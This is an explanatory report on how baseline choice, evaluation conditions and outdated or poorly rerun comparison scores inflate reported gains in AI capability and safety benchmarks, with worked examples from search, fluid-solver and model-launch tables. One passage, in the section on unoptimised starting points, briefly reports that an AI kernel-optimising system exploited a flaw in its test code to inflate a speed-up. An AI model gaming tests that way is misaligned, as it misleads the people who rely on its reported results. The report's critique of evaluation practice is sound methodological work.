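# Baseline choice and inflated improvement claims in AI capability and safety reports

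## What a reported improvement consists of

Announcements of new AI models and papers on new AI methods nearly always claim an improvement, meaning the difference between the new system's score on some test and an older system's score. The people making the claim usually choose both what to compare the new system with and how to run the comparison. Those choices can make the improvement look several times larger or smaller without any change to the new system.

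Most of the tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers treat the results as a sign of progress on some wider task, such as recognising images. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar definition. The score is often the percentage of problems the system gets right. Developers publish scores in launch announcements and model cards. A model card, a format proposed by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its test results under various conditions. Some developers call theirs a system card, and such documents now cover safety tests as well as tests of ability.

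The baseline, or comparator, is what authors compare a new result against. It can be an older model, a rival's model, a simpler method, a group of people who took the same test, or a figure from an earlier paper. A demanding choice is the prior-best figure, which is the best result known on the benchmark before the new one.

Every score also depends on its evaluation conditions, meaning everything about the test run except the model, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts at each question, the limits on time and length, and the scoring. Many of these are settings of the harness, the software around the model during a test. Test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering, for instance on longer reasoning, matters a lot for recent models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government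 AI evaluators, asks testers to record even which company's servers ran the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, likewise says that a comparison can't be fair unless authors state how much computation was allowed for answering.

### Splitting the gain in two

Write N(c′) for the score of the new model N under conditions c′, and B(c) for the score of the baseline B under conditions c. The headline gain, the improvement as announced, is N(c′) − B(c). Both the model and the conditions differ between those two scores. To separate their effects, add and subtract B(c′), the score the baseline would get under the new model's conditions:

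N(c′) − B(c) = [N(c′) − B(c′)] + [B(c′) − B(c)]

The equal-conditions gain is N(c′) − B(c′). The rest of the reported improvement, B(c′) − B(c), is what the old model would have gained from better conditions alone.

Suppose an older model, B, scored 60 at release with a plain prompt and short answers, and scores 68 with longer reasoning and a search tool. A new model, N, scores 66 under the old conditions and 72 under the richer ones. A competitor's model scores 70 under the richer conditions. If all five scores are accurate, N's gain can be accurately reported in four ways. A launch table that compares N's 72 with B's 60 shows a gain of 12 points, but B makes up 8 of those points when given the same tool and time to reason. N's gain over B is therefore 4 points under the richer conditions, and it is 6 under the old ones. Its gain over the competitor is 2 points under the richer conditions.

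Which difference matters depends on what the reader has to decide. A customer who already uses B, and can attach the search tool to either model, would gain 4 points by switching to N. The 2-point difference matters to a customer who could buy the competitor's model instead. The 12-point difference is correct for someone moving from B in its old set-up to N in the new one, but they could get two thirds of that gain by keeping B and adding the search tool. A difference in conditions can also make the headline gain too small, as would probably happen if B had ten attempts per question and N had one.

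These calculations are possible only if somebody has run the old model under the new conditions. The smallest differences may also be due to chance. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone, so N's lead over the competitor might well disappear on a different 500 questions.

### Why the split is not unique

The equation above changes the conditions first, raising the score from 60 to 68, and then the model, raising it from 68 to 72. Changing the model first raises the score from 60 to 66, and changing the conditions then raises it to 72. In this order, the model accounts for 6 points and the conditions for 6, rather than 4 and 8. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the richer conditions add 8 points to B's score but only 6 to N's, which statisticians call an interaction. Perhaps N can already do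 some of what the search tool helps B do. Averaging the two orders gives 5 points for the model and 7 for the conditions, but someone choosing between the models would see a difference of 4 or 6 points, depending on the conditions. It is more useful to report the gain under equal conditions and state what those conditions were.

Interactions can also favour the new model. If N's training included a lot of practice with the search tool and B's included none, B might climb only from 60 to 61 when it gets the tool. The equal-conditions gain would then be 11 of the 12 points. It is right to count all 11, because the ability to use the tool is part of what the developer built.

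This makes "equal conditions" hard to define. Using the same prompt for both models can put B at a disadvantage if the prompt suits N better. NAAIMES sensibly recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings should stay fixed for some purposes, but when the aim is to find out what each model can do, the tester should look for the conditions that produce its best performance, which is known as elicitation. Fairness then means putting equal effort into elicitation for each model, which is much harder for outsiders to check than whether the prompts were identical.

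### Points, percentages and errors

The same scores can also be reported as improvements of different sizes. A rise from 60% to 72% correct is a gain of 12 percentage points. It is also a 20% higher score, since 12 is a fifth of 60, and a 30% reduction in errors, since the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 28%.

| Comparison | Points | Increase in score | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
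| B, old conditions, to N, richer conditions (60 to 72) | 12 | 20% | 30% |
| B to N, old conditions (60 to 66) | 6 | 10% | 15% |
| B to N, richer conditions (68 to 72) | 4 | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Competitor to N, richer conditions (70 to 72) | 2 | 2.9% | 6.7% |

A 12.5% reduction in errors sounds about as large as a 12-point gain, but from a baseline score of 68% it is a gain of only 4 points. Relative score gains look largest near the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% doubles the score but removes only about 2% of the errors. Error reductions look largest near the top, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. Both measures are valid, and counting errors may well be right for a system that has to work unattended. But every percentage change is relative to a baseline, which readers can't work out from the percentage alone.

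The size of a reported improvement can depend heavily on the baseline, as an example from search research shows. In January 2019, two researchers tested BERT, then a new language model, on a Microsoft benchmark in which systems rank passages of web text by their relevance to a query. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the test score as 0.359, up from 0.281 for the best system five days earlier. It describes this as a gain of around eight points, or roughly 30%, where a point is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Microsoft's own baseline, a keyword-matching method called BM25, scored 0.165. Against BM25, the same result is a gain of 19 points, and the survey could truthfully have said that it "more than doubles the baseline". The survey used the stronger baseline, and the gain was still large enough to change the field.

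### A decade of gains that did not accumulate

Search researchers had by then already shown, for the first time on a large scale, how weak baselines affect a literature. The task was ad hoc retrieval, which means ranking a fixed collection of documents for queries that are new to the system. Researchers share test collections from TREC, a yearly evaluation exercise, and mostly report average precision, a score that rises as relevant documents move nearer the top of the list. If each paper's improvement were real and later authors built on it, scores on a given collection should rise over the years.

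*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) checked whether reported improvements in search had added up over time. It surveyed papers from SIGIR, a leading conference on search, from 1998 to 2008, and from a second conference, CIKM, from 2004 to 2008. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009), a workshop paper on the same survey, reports that 108 papers gave scores on TREC collections. The team tabulated the "before" and "after" scores from each. A great many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but the scores showed no upward trend. Many new results from 2008 were below the median entry of a decade earlier. On one collection, the free search system Terrier scored 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The papers used 83 different variants of the test collections, which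 made the lack of progress hard to notice. Scores did improve steadily on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the method could detect progress.

Later writers often overstate the survey by citing it as proof that search technology stood still for ten years. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, noticed that the survey's best-known graphs mix experiments on short queries with experiments on long ones, although the top TREC scores usually came from systems that used the long queries. When only short queries are counted, more than one published result beats the best comparable TREC score on every collection in those graphs, and on two collections most of them do. The survey's finding about weak baselines still holds after this correction.

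In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, argued that neural networks had made the problem worse. Lin took a recent paper whose neural model scored 0.2971, against 0.2865 for query expansion, an older technique that adds related words to the query. After Lin tuned query expansion over a wide grid of settings, it scored 0.2973, which eliminated the neural model's reported improvement.

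Two cases prove little about a whole field, so Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, repeated the survey in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), using the same 2004 collection as Lin. They found 109 papers from 2005 onward with usable scores. In 36 of them, a third, the baseline was below the median entry from 2004. In 65, even the best result was below query expansion with its default settings. Only six beat the best 2004 entry, and the highest score dated from 2009. Yang and colleagues point out that some of the papers had aims other than raising scores, such as speed, but it is hard to explain a third of the baselines that way.

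The team then added five neural models to a well-tuned baseline. Only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. DRMM's original paper had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, or 2.4 points. On top of the strong baseline, it added 1.4 points in one version of the experiment and 1.2 in the other. The test used one software toolkit's versions of the models and little training data, which may partly explain why the gain was about half as large. But the result fits what Kharazmi and colleagues had found when they applied nine techniques for diversifying search results to 71 existing systems. On one of their two measures, the most successful technique significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak systems, 29 of the 42 middling ones and 3 of the 10 strong ones. Seven of the nine techniques improved none of the strong systems. This is the same interaction problem, except that the gain varies with the starting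 system instead of the test conditions. A gain over a weak baseline is therefore a poor guide to the gain over a strong one, and subtracting a few points doesn't correct for the difference.

BERT arrived during this argument, and other teams confirmed its gain within weeks. A year after the essay, Lin publicly took back the scepticism about neural ranking in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for the journal's December 2019 issue. A literature full of weak baselines can therefore contain real advances, but readers can't identify them by the size of the announced gain.

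### Where baseline choice sits among other faults

Liao and colleagues used 107 critical surveys from across machine learning to classify the ways evaluations fail. They divide the failures into problems of internal validity, where the comparison on a given benchmark is unsound, and problems of external validity, where the comparison is sound but the benchmark represents the wider task poorly. Inadequate baselines are a problem of internal validity, as are differing implementations of the same method, faulty test sets and overuse of one test set.

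Contamination is a test-set fault in which test questions, or near-copies of them, appear in the training data. Liao and colleagues cite a popular image benchmark in which 10% of the test pictures had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. Contamination makes N(c′) too high as a measure of ability, and rerunning B under the same conditions does not correct this.

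Choosing favourable benchmarks is a separate problem. A developer who tests on twenty benchmarks and reports only the best eight may have measured every reported gain correctly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists this practice separately from picking weak competitors, and identifies another pitfall, which is that authors usually re-score the competitors themselves. Re-scoring the baseline is also how one obtains B(c′), so correcting for unequal conditions gives the person reporting the gain control over one more number.

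This kind of inflation can happen without anyone deceiving. A baseline's old score is already on file and costs nothing, whereas a new run takes money and time. Test software improves between releases, so c and c′ come to differ without anyone intending it. Lin mainly blames unequal tuning budgets, meaning unequal effort spent searching for good settings. Work on the baseline can only shrink the author's own reported gain, and Lin suspects confirmation bias but expressly does not allege misconduct. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt admit to the habits they criticise, including failing to identify the source of a gain, and they point to reviewers' appetite for technical novelty. Publication probably also favours weaker baselines. If a top conference expects a win, as Lin reports, then of two equally careful papers, the one that happened to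 start from a weaker baseline is more likely to be published.

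## Choosing which model or method to compare against

A developer launching a model can choose from many models to compare it against. In September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 53 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts this 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its Flash class, and 12 points above the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon scored 1 point higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the same as GPT-6 Astra. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, ranked higher, according to 智东西's launch-day news report *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026).

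All seven scores come from the same index, so changing only the baseline turns a 23-point lead into a deficit. The table lists the usual baselines and the mistakes each can lead to, even when every reported number is correct.

| Comparator | Question it answers | What readers may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | What does a user of the old model gain by upgrading? | The new model beats its rivals |
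| The strongest rival | Has the best available performance improved? | The new model is the best buy |
| A rival of equal price | What should a customer with a fixed budget choose? | The winner is the more capable model |
| A simple or classical method | Is the new kind of system needed at all? | The system ranks high among systems of its own kind |
| An unoptimised starting point | How far has the work come since the first draft? | The result is that much better than what people use now |
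| A past trend | Is progress faster than it was? | The new model is far ahead of the others |
| Human workers | Can the system do the job? | The system beats other systems |

### Classical methods

Some of the largest errors occur in comparisons with classical methods. Scientists describe flowing air and water with partial differential equations, which computers solve using numerical methods that specialists have refined for decades. A neural network can learn to approximate the solutions, and its main appeal is speed. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to find every article that solved fluid equations this way and compared the network's speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method.

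They checked the main claim of each of the 76 articles against two rules. First, the comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any numerical solver runs faster at lower accuracy. Without this rule, running the same solver less accurately could count as a speedup of orders of magnitude. Second, the numerical method had to be efficient for the equation being solved. Sixty articles broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. Those that passed tended to report smaller gains.

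McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the network in seven. The most cited article had reported that its network was up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64-by-64 grid, but the network was 7 times faster than a different standard method on a 7-by-7 grid. A second network went from 80 times faster than its baseline to slightly slower, and a third went from 12 times faster to between 35 and 500 times slower.

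The ten were mostly well-known articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure is more reliable, but it depends on two specialists' judgement, covers only fluid-related problems and stops in April 2023. It also does not show whether the papers misreported their measurements. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes the 60 papers as having underreported the baselines, which is slightly inaccurate. Their timings may all have been correct, but the solver they timed was slow or needlessly exact. Three of the articles had a stronger baseline in the results or the appendix and used a weaker one in the abstract.

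Authors can also leave out the baseline. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles that used a type of network already known to be slower than standard solvers. Only five mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers. A survey of published comparisons therefore misses many comparisons that would have shown the new method doing worse.

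Comparing against a cheap baseline doesn't always eliminate a reported gain. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) examined methods that use large language models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These methods cost much more to train and run than older ones. Podstawski ran four cheap methods on 24 tasks from three recent studies, using the same training and test sets as those studies. Podstawski gave each method 50 tuning trials and chose its settings without looking at the test scores. The target on each task was the highest average that the study reported for any method using a language model, which is demanding for a single cheap method to match.

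Correct & Smooth, the most successful cheap method, makes a first guess from weighted word counts and then adjusts it using the item's neighbours in the network. It fell short of the target by a median of 2.3 percentage points, and on 15 of the 24 tasks it came within 3 points or did better. Podstawski could test for statistical significance on 22 tasks; the language models were significantly better on 12 of them and Correct & Smooth on one. On Reddit data, the language models led by almost 11 points. Many of the gains are therefore real, and a buyer would have to decide whether two or three points are worth the cost.

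Podstawski did not rerun the compute-heavy methods. The three studies may not be typical, because they are limited to work whose data splits could be recovered. Podstawski also decided to report one fixed version of each low-compute method only after seeing interim results. That rule probably works against the low-compute methods, since it rules out picking the best version for each task.

### Unoptimised starting points

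Engineers who speed up software often compare the final version with the first one. This is a natural way to measure a project's progress, but the first version may be very bad. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from work in which language models rewrite kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The best version of one kernel ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the baseline from which the search had started.

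The search's result was 10.6 times as fast as the draft and 2.03 times as fast as the fair baseline. Dividing 10.6 by 2.03 shows that the fair baseline was already about 5.2 times as fast as the draft before the search began. Crediting the search with a 10.6-fold improvement wrongly includes that 5.2-fold difference.

This example is a single kernel from a four-day pilot with 619 language model calls, and Chen uses it to argue for a new testing tool. It shows how the inflation works but not how common it is. Chen sees the same fault in a public case, Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, whose claimed speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. But by Chen's own account, that system exploited a flaw in the test code, which has little to do with the baseline.

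Two other comparisons in the paper are more useful to a prospective user. On a public set of kernel tasks, the language model produced a correct program for 51% of them. The median speed-up over the ordinary version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, was 1.0001 times, so the typical gain over software programmers already have was effectively zero. Chen also replaced the language model with random changes to the code. On easy tasks the random search ended with an equally fast kernel, and the language model's advantage was that it wasted fewer attempts. Only 3 of the random search's 20 attempts were usable, compared with 11 to 14 for the language model.

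### Rivals in launch tables

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of results and five comparison models: OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table below takes six of those rows and compares Astra first with its predecessor and then with the best model shown from another company.

| Test | Astra's score | Lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead over best outside model shown |
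|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6 | 42.2 | 12.0 (Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 | 23.3 | 10.0 (Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 20.6 | 2.1 (Fable 5.1) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 (Opus 5) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 0.3 | −4.5 (Fable 5.1) |

These six rows show the range but exaggerate the typical difference. Across the 25 capability tests with scores for both Sol and an outside model, Astra's median lead is 6.9 points over Sol and 4.6 over the best outside model. Sol outscored the best outside model on four of the 25, so comparing a new model with its predecessor does not always make its lead look larger.

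OpenAI did print results that count against its own slogans. The page calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, but all three Claude models score higher on the Intelligence Index. It also calls Astra the "best model for software engineering to date", but at least one Claude model beats it, by a point or less, on three of the six coding tests. Readers can find these discrepancies in the table, but most people will only see the headline.

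The table has many gaps. Sol appears in 38 of the 40 rows, Fable 5.1 in 17 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8. Thirteen rows have no outside model, including five of the six rows on alignment, so most of the safety claims rest on a comparison with OpenAI's own earlier model. OpenAI had a good reason for leaving the two Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests, since they refuse most of the questions, but that doesn't explain why Opus 5 and the Gemini model are missing from the same rows.

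Other current models don't appear in OpenAI's tables. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and Astra led with 69%. Grok 4.6 scored 67%, GLM-5.3 scored 62% and Sol scored 60%. Grok, which isn't in OpenAI's table, was much closer to Astra than Sol was. On the coding test DeepSWE, Meta had reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 at its maximum reasoning setting earlier in the week of Astra's launch, according to the software company Vellum. That is higher than Astra's 74.1%, but DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points and the results don't firmly establish which model is better on the test. OpenAI also could hardly have been expected to rebuild its tables within days.

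A lower-tier model can also be the stronger baseline. Google's Flash model scored 11 points higher on the Intelligence Index than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the higher-tier model, so comparing a flagship with Flash was a harder test at the time, even though it may look unfair.

Google has faced a similar complaint about Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented as a model for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a self-described machine-run site, reports that Google's chart left out Claude Sonnet 5.5, a close competitor on the Vals Index. The article gives scores of 68.90 for Argon and 67.04 for Sonnet 5.5 on the index, which tests financial, legal, tax and coding work. 智东西 names Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 among the models Argon beat on that index. The absence of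 Sonnet 5.5 from this list fits the report but doesn't confirm it, since the list ends with "and other models" (in Chinese).

If the report is right, Argon was still first, by 1.9 points, and the omission only kept readers from learning how narrow the lead was. The same site counts 19 rows in Google's table, with Argon behind in five, so Google did disclose some losses.

A rival model run at a different reasoning setting, which controls its test-time compute, is effectively a different baseline. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. This is generous to rivals, but one column may then mix several settings, so a customer who picks a single setting may not get all the scores in it. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes a slightly different rule for an earlier model. Google used rivals' own published figures at the maximum reasoning setting where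 these existed, and the best available figures otherwise. Artificial Analysis puts the setting beside each model's name, which is clearer than either approach.

An employer can't learn from any of these tables whether a model does the work well enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

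### Rivals of equal price

Price comparisons have the same problem, because there is more than one price. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reported in November that the new models cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. This is true of list prices. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charges $10 and $50.

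However, models use very different numbers of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the average cost of a task on its index at $26.54 with Fable at its maximum setting. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put the cost for Astra, also at its maximum setting, at $6.25. If the tasks did not change between the two tests, Fable costs about four times as much per task, even though it is 20% cheaper per token. Fable also had the highest score on the index, so some customers will pay that much. A customer who wants to compare models at equal cost per task would still have to compare Astra with Fable at a lower setting.

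At launch, Argon was cheaper than Astra only because of a 50% introductory discount with no announced end date. Artificial Analysis reported that Argon matched Astra at 60% of the cost per task ($1.99 against $3.26). At the standard price, Argon would cost $3.98 per task, about 1.2 times as much as Astra. Artificial Analysis explained this prominently, but 智东西 put the 60% in its headline without the explanation.

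### A service or a single model

It isn't always clear what counts as one model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. When Fable refuses a question, a tester can send it to another model, called a fallback, so the resulting score is for a combination of models.

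OpenAI treated Fable 5.1 in three different ways on one page, all disclosed in footnotes. On a test of medical questions, it let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused. On two other tests, including one on exploiting software flaws, it reported Mythos's scores in the Fable columns. It left Fable out of the biology and chemistry tests.

A score that includes the fallback's answers suits customers, because they receive those answers, and counting every refusal as a failure would make the service look worse than it is. A researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do needs the Mythos score, because a fallback hides the model's ability on the questions it was not allowed to answer. Using either score for the other purpose is a mistake. The fallback may account for part of the drop on the medical test, from 60.9% for the older Fable 5 to 58.1% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI mentions the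 fallback only for Fable 5.1, and the substitute, Opus 5, scored 56.4% alone.

Artificial Analysis labels its entry for the newest version "Max, Default Fallback", so readers can see that they are looking at a service. This labeling seems to be the best available solution. Comparing such an entry with a single model is fair for a customer choosing between products, but it is poor evidence about which company has trained the better model.

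### Trends as baselines

A trend can also serve as a baseline. The analyst fits a line to earlier scores, extends it to the date of the new model and reports how far the new score lies above it. Dividing that distance by the slope of the line gives the number of months the model is "ahead of trend". The result depends on which period and models the analyst uses to fit the line.

Google took a little over seven months to gain the 23 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Argon, or about 3 points a month. Four weeks after Argon, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis scored 9 points higher than Argon. At the earlier rate, the gain would have been about 3 points, so Carbon was about 6 points, or two months, ahead of Google's trend. However, Artificial Analysis had revised its index in the meantime, so this comparison mixes two scales.

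A line through the best models from any company gives a different result. Carbon took first place with a score of 59, and Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released twelve days later, at 65. That is a rate of about 15 points a month, which would make the improvement from almost any later model look slow. Twelve days is too short to establish a trend, but a year or two of data has the same problem, less visibly, when it includes only a few important releases.

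The two lines also measure different things. Google's 23-point gain in seven months brought Argon level with Astra, so much of that steep rise was catching up. The rise is good evidence of Google's own progress, but much weaker evidence of the pace of AI in general.

Claims that progress has sped up need particular care because the analyst chooses where the old trend ends and the new one begins. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the sharpest bend will find some acceleration even in a steady series with random ups and downs. It helps to fix the period before the new score is known, or to show how the result changes with different starting dates. A trend that holds up under these checks can be informative in a way that no single rival model is, because it doesn't depend on which competitor released a model that month.

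### The case for the predecessor

Developers have good reasons to compare a new model with their previous one. Existing customers have built products around the old model and need to know what will change. The developer can also run both models in the same software with the same settings, which is harder with a competitor's model that may refuse to answer the questions. Researchers can judge the effect of a training change better by comparing two models from one company than by comparing two models that differ in everything.

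Comparing a model with its predecessor also exposes losses that a comparison with rivals would hide. On a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 90 points above Sol overall, on a scale like the one used for chess players, but Astra's presentation was worse. Carbon answered more factual questions correctly than Argon, but its hallucination rate, a measure of how readily it makes things up, rose from 4% to 11%. Carbon's rate was still far below the 50% of both Astra and Opus 5.5, so a comparison with only those rivals would hide the increase.

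This defence applies only to people who use the old model, and many customers use something else, sometimes from the same company. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, which is useful to people who found the old version slow. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that it won't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone already using Opus 5.5 for everyday work would learn very little from even a careful comparison of Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1.

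## Old, copied and understated figures for the baseline

Authors can choose the right model to compare against and still give too low a score for it. They may copy the first published score, although other researchers have since got better results from the same model. They may run the model badly themselves, for instance with a prompt or length limit that doesn't suit it. Or they may collect scores from sources that ran the test under different conditions, and put them in one table beside a new model tested under the best conditions. A baseline that is 5 points too low makes the headline gain 5 points too large. The same mistakes can also make a baseline too high, but authors are more likely to notice an error that makes their own work look bad.

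### Better scores already in print

Anyone can spot an out-of-date score by comparing a paper's table with earlier papers, but doing this for a whole field takes a lot of reading. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, automated this work for graph machine learning, in which models learn from networks such as molecules. Ritzert started from a few well-known papers and followed citations to the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. Language models then screened the abstracts, found the results tables and extracted the scores. By 15 October 2026 the collection held 27,723 results on 111 datasets, from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

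Ritzert then checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset. This was true of at least one result in 67.1% of the papers. That threshold is easy to meet, because the average paper contributes 31 results and only one has to be out of date. Of the individual results that Ritzert could compare, 16.8% had a significantly better score already published. The share rises to 24.8% when scores published later also count. The papers could not have cited those later scores, but someone who takes one of these outdated results as a baseline today will still get a figure that is too low.

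Ritzert also measured how much of the gap between a baseline and the best method the better scores close. Suppose a paper reports a score of 70 for a baseline, another paper has got 76 from it, and the best method of any kind scores 80. The better score closes 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the gap. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert examined, the better score closed at least half the gap. If a new method scored 80, its announced lead of 10 points over the baseline would shrink to 4.

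The problem varies a lot between datasets. On Actor, 29.6% of the individual results were below an already published figure. On Amazon-ratings, 45% of the tables had a baseline that Ritzert calls drastically lower than the published figures, and on Peptides-struct 37% did. Rates were lower for OGB, a family of datasets with a public leaderboard where authors can look up the best scores. The leaderboard probably helps, though OGB also supplies standard training and test sets, which make scores easier to reproduce.

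LRGB, a newer family that includes Peptides-struct, also had lower rates of out-of-date results, perhaps because researchers have had less time to improve on the first scores. But three quarters of the out-of-date LRGB results that Ritzert examined were wrong by at least half the distance to the top, compared with 26.2% for citation datasets. One reason is that GCN, a simple method, has the best score on Peptides-struct, while the paper that introduced LRGB gave it a much lower one. Ritzert and three colleagues had already reported in 2023 that such low figures made newer transformer-based methods look like a bigger improvement than they were.

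Several features of the study raise its counts. It matches methods by name, so a better score may belong to a version of GCN with extra components. It treats any difference as significant when neither paper reports how much its scores vary between runs, and about one paper in five omits this. Popular baselines also have many published runs, so the best score will be partly luck, and Ritzert did not correct for this. The software must also have missed some better scores, which lowers the counts. In ten papers checked by hand, it found only 63.9% of the relevant results, although 99.2% of those it extracted were right. The figure of 67.1% is therefore uncertain, but a fault this common is unlikely to be an artefact of the matching.

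The counts also combine two kinds of mistake. A paper's baseline can be low because its authors copied an old score or because they reran the method and got a poor one.

### Poor reruns

A baseline figure can be wrong even when the baseline is the same model before some extra training. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven popular papers where this seems to have happened. The papers used reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of answer that earn rewards more likely. Some reported surprising results, such as large improvements from random rewards or from training on a single problem.

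Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in these papers with those in the official releases of Qwen, the family of open Alibaba models trained in the papers, and in a standardised evaluation by a separate research team. They concluded that the size of the improvement was unclear for most of the seven papers because the starting scores were far too low. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after the additional training than the original model had in a proper test.

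*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the starting score as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in the critique. The table shows the paper's gains recalculated from the higher score.

| What earned the reward | Reported gain, from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
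|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Answers known to be wrong | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers to one training problem | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Writing the answer in the right format | 16.4 | 1.5 |

Raising the starting score from 49.4% to 64.3% cuts every gain by the same 14.9 points, which also changes how the gains compare with each other. The paper's most striking result was that random rewards worked nearly as well as real ones. With the higher starting score, random rewards produce less than half the gain that comes from rewarding correct answers, down from about three quarters. The gain from rewarding the format alone becomes too small to distinguish from chance on 500 questions. Graphcore Research notes that part of the claimed improvement remains.

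The right-hand column also compares scores from different test set-ups. The 64.3% comes from a better set-up, while the trained models' scores still come from the original one. A better set-up might have raised those scores too, and if it had added the same 14.9 points, the reported gains would have been correct. The recalculated gains are therefore best treated as low estimates. Finding the actual gains requires testing both versions of the model in the same set-up. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and the individual answers so that others can do this.

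They also admit that some of their comparisons aren't fully fair, because Alibaba's official scores come from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, while some of the trained models were given none. They argue that training which improves a model's reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training. That seems right if the claim is about new reasoning ability, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the training improved the model under fixed conditions. This problem doesn't affect the table, because the 64.3% came from a test without worked examples.

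Other evidence also suggests that the test set-up lowered the starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team behind the criticised paper later reported that a prompt they called spurious improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, which marks up a question as a turn in a conversation, substantially lowers the scores of two untrained Qwen models. Researchers who use the template are therefore likely to underestimate the starting score, even if they test the model the same way before and after training. The same study found that a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions gained very little from the same reinforcement learning.

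Models are easy to underrate before reinforcement learning because they have not yet learned to put an answer where the scoring program looks for it. Reinforcement learning teaches them this quickly. Chandak and colleagues list several other mistakes that understate the baseline, including using the wrong sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, and setting too short a limit on answer length.

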